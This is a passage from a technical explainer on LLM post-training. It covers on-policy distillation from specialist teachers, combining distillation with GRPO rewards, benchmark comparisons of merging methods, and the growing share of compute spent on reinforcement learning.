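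Unlike a verifier's reward, this advantage depends on what the teacher would write, not on whether the answer is right. Suppose the student solves the problem by listing pairs of divisors, a method it chooses with probability 0.10 and the teacher with probability 0.02. The choice gets an advantage of −1.61 even though it leads to the right answer, 24.

SFT on a teacher's solutions trains the student to copy the teacher, but it doesn't show the student how the teacher would continue after one of the student's own mistakes. Distillation can also use the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position, instead of a single target token. Training on the student's own text should also limit forgetting, as with self-distillation.

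Using only the sampled token makes the gradient noisy, and DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it computes the full sum over all possible tokens instead. Storing a probability for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position would take too much space, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

A compromise is to sum only over the teacher's most likely tokens, but the loss is then no longer lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities. If the sum contained only one token and the teacher gave it a probability of 0.8, the loss would be lowest when the student gave it 0.29. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, correct this by adding $\pi_T(v)-\pi_\theta(v)$ to each term, which moves the minimum back to 0.8. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with the divergence in the other direction,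 weighted by the teacher's probabilities, on text the student still writes itself.

### How well distillation combines specialists

Ma, Wei and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, compared the alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Every method started from the same SFT model and covered mathematics, instruction following (IFBench and IFEval) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified). The last column averages the three domains on a scale where 0 is the SFT model's score and 1 is the score of the specialist for each domain. The other columns are percentages.

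| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialists | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, domains mixed | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, one domain at a time | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 0.78 |
| SFT on the specialists' outputs | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 0.82 |
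| Combining the specialists' parameters | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 0.86 |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 0.94 |

Distillation performed best and most evenly across domains, but its lead over mixed reinforcement learning was small. In the two domains where Ma and colleagues give a figure, it needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples, against 150,000 to 180,000 for mixed training. The distillation count seems to leave out the samples used to train the specialists, so the whole process may not need fewer samples. A clearer advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run in one domain doesn't affect the others.

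MOPD's advantage over simpler methods is disputed. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text matched MOPD, and combining the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. The way the parameters are combined matters a great deal. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, averaging the specialists' parameters kept only a third of the gain, while adding up each specialist's changes to the starting model produced the 0.86 in the table.

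Distillation gave good but uneven results on the full-sized MiMo-V2-Flash. The student rose from 89.3% to 94.1% on AIME 2025, slightly above its teacher's 93.9%, and from 67.8% to 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, just below the teacher's 74.2%. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it started 9.2 points behind its teacher and gained only 2.9, and its creative writing score fell by 3.9 points. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also reports that some scores peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined.

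### Teachers, demonstrations and rewards in one update

A student that only imitates its teacher has little reason to surpass it, and it can lose correct methods that the teacher seldom uses. Xiaomi therefore added GRPO's advantage to the distillation advantage by default:

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t)}+\alpha A^{\text{GRPO}}$$

With $\alpha=1$, the choice to list pairs of divisors in a correct completion gets $-1.61+1.73=+0.12$, so training still reinforces this method. The forgotten factor in completion 3 gets $-3.58$. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same combination in the later MiMo-V2.5, where a fixed copy of the student also acts as a teacher on some prompts to keep the student from drifting.

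*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) tested another combination of teaching and reinforcement learning on small models. After training on mathematics with this method, Qwen3-1.7B scored 38.7% on LiveCodeBench and 65.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both scores were higher than those of the other methods compared. With 16 attempts, the method also had the best or joint best score on all six reasoning tests.

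Written demonstrations can be added to a reinforcement learning update in two ways. The simpler is to add an SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss, as *VAPO* does with the model's own correct completions. The other is to put a demonstration into a GRPO group. If a correct demonstration joins eight wrong completions, it gets an advantage of +2.83 and each wrong completion gets −0.35. The demonstration provides a training signal on hard problems, but it also brings back some of SFT's risk of forgetting.

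### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning was a small addition to DeepSeek-R1's pretraining. By late 2026 it could take more GPU time than pretraining itself. Lambert compiled these figures:

| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
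| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is rough, because its developer, Thinking Machines, did not publish the number of GPUs used for pretraining. Lambert also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% to 55%.

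GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic. Pretraining processes all the tokens of a text at once, which keeps the processors busy. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text one token at a time, and for each token the hardware reads the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Some GPUs also sit nearly idle while the longest completions finish. If a GPU did a third as much arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, Beam's ratio would fall from 1.7 to about 0.6. Developers can raise the arithmetic done per hour by making better use of each read from memory. For example, MiMo-V2-Flash has small extra layers that predict the next few tokens, which the main model then checks all at once. This makes generation up to 2.6 times as fast.
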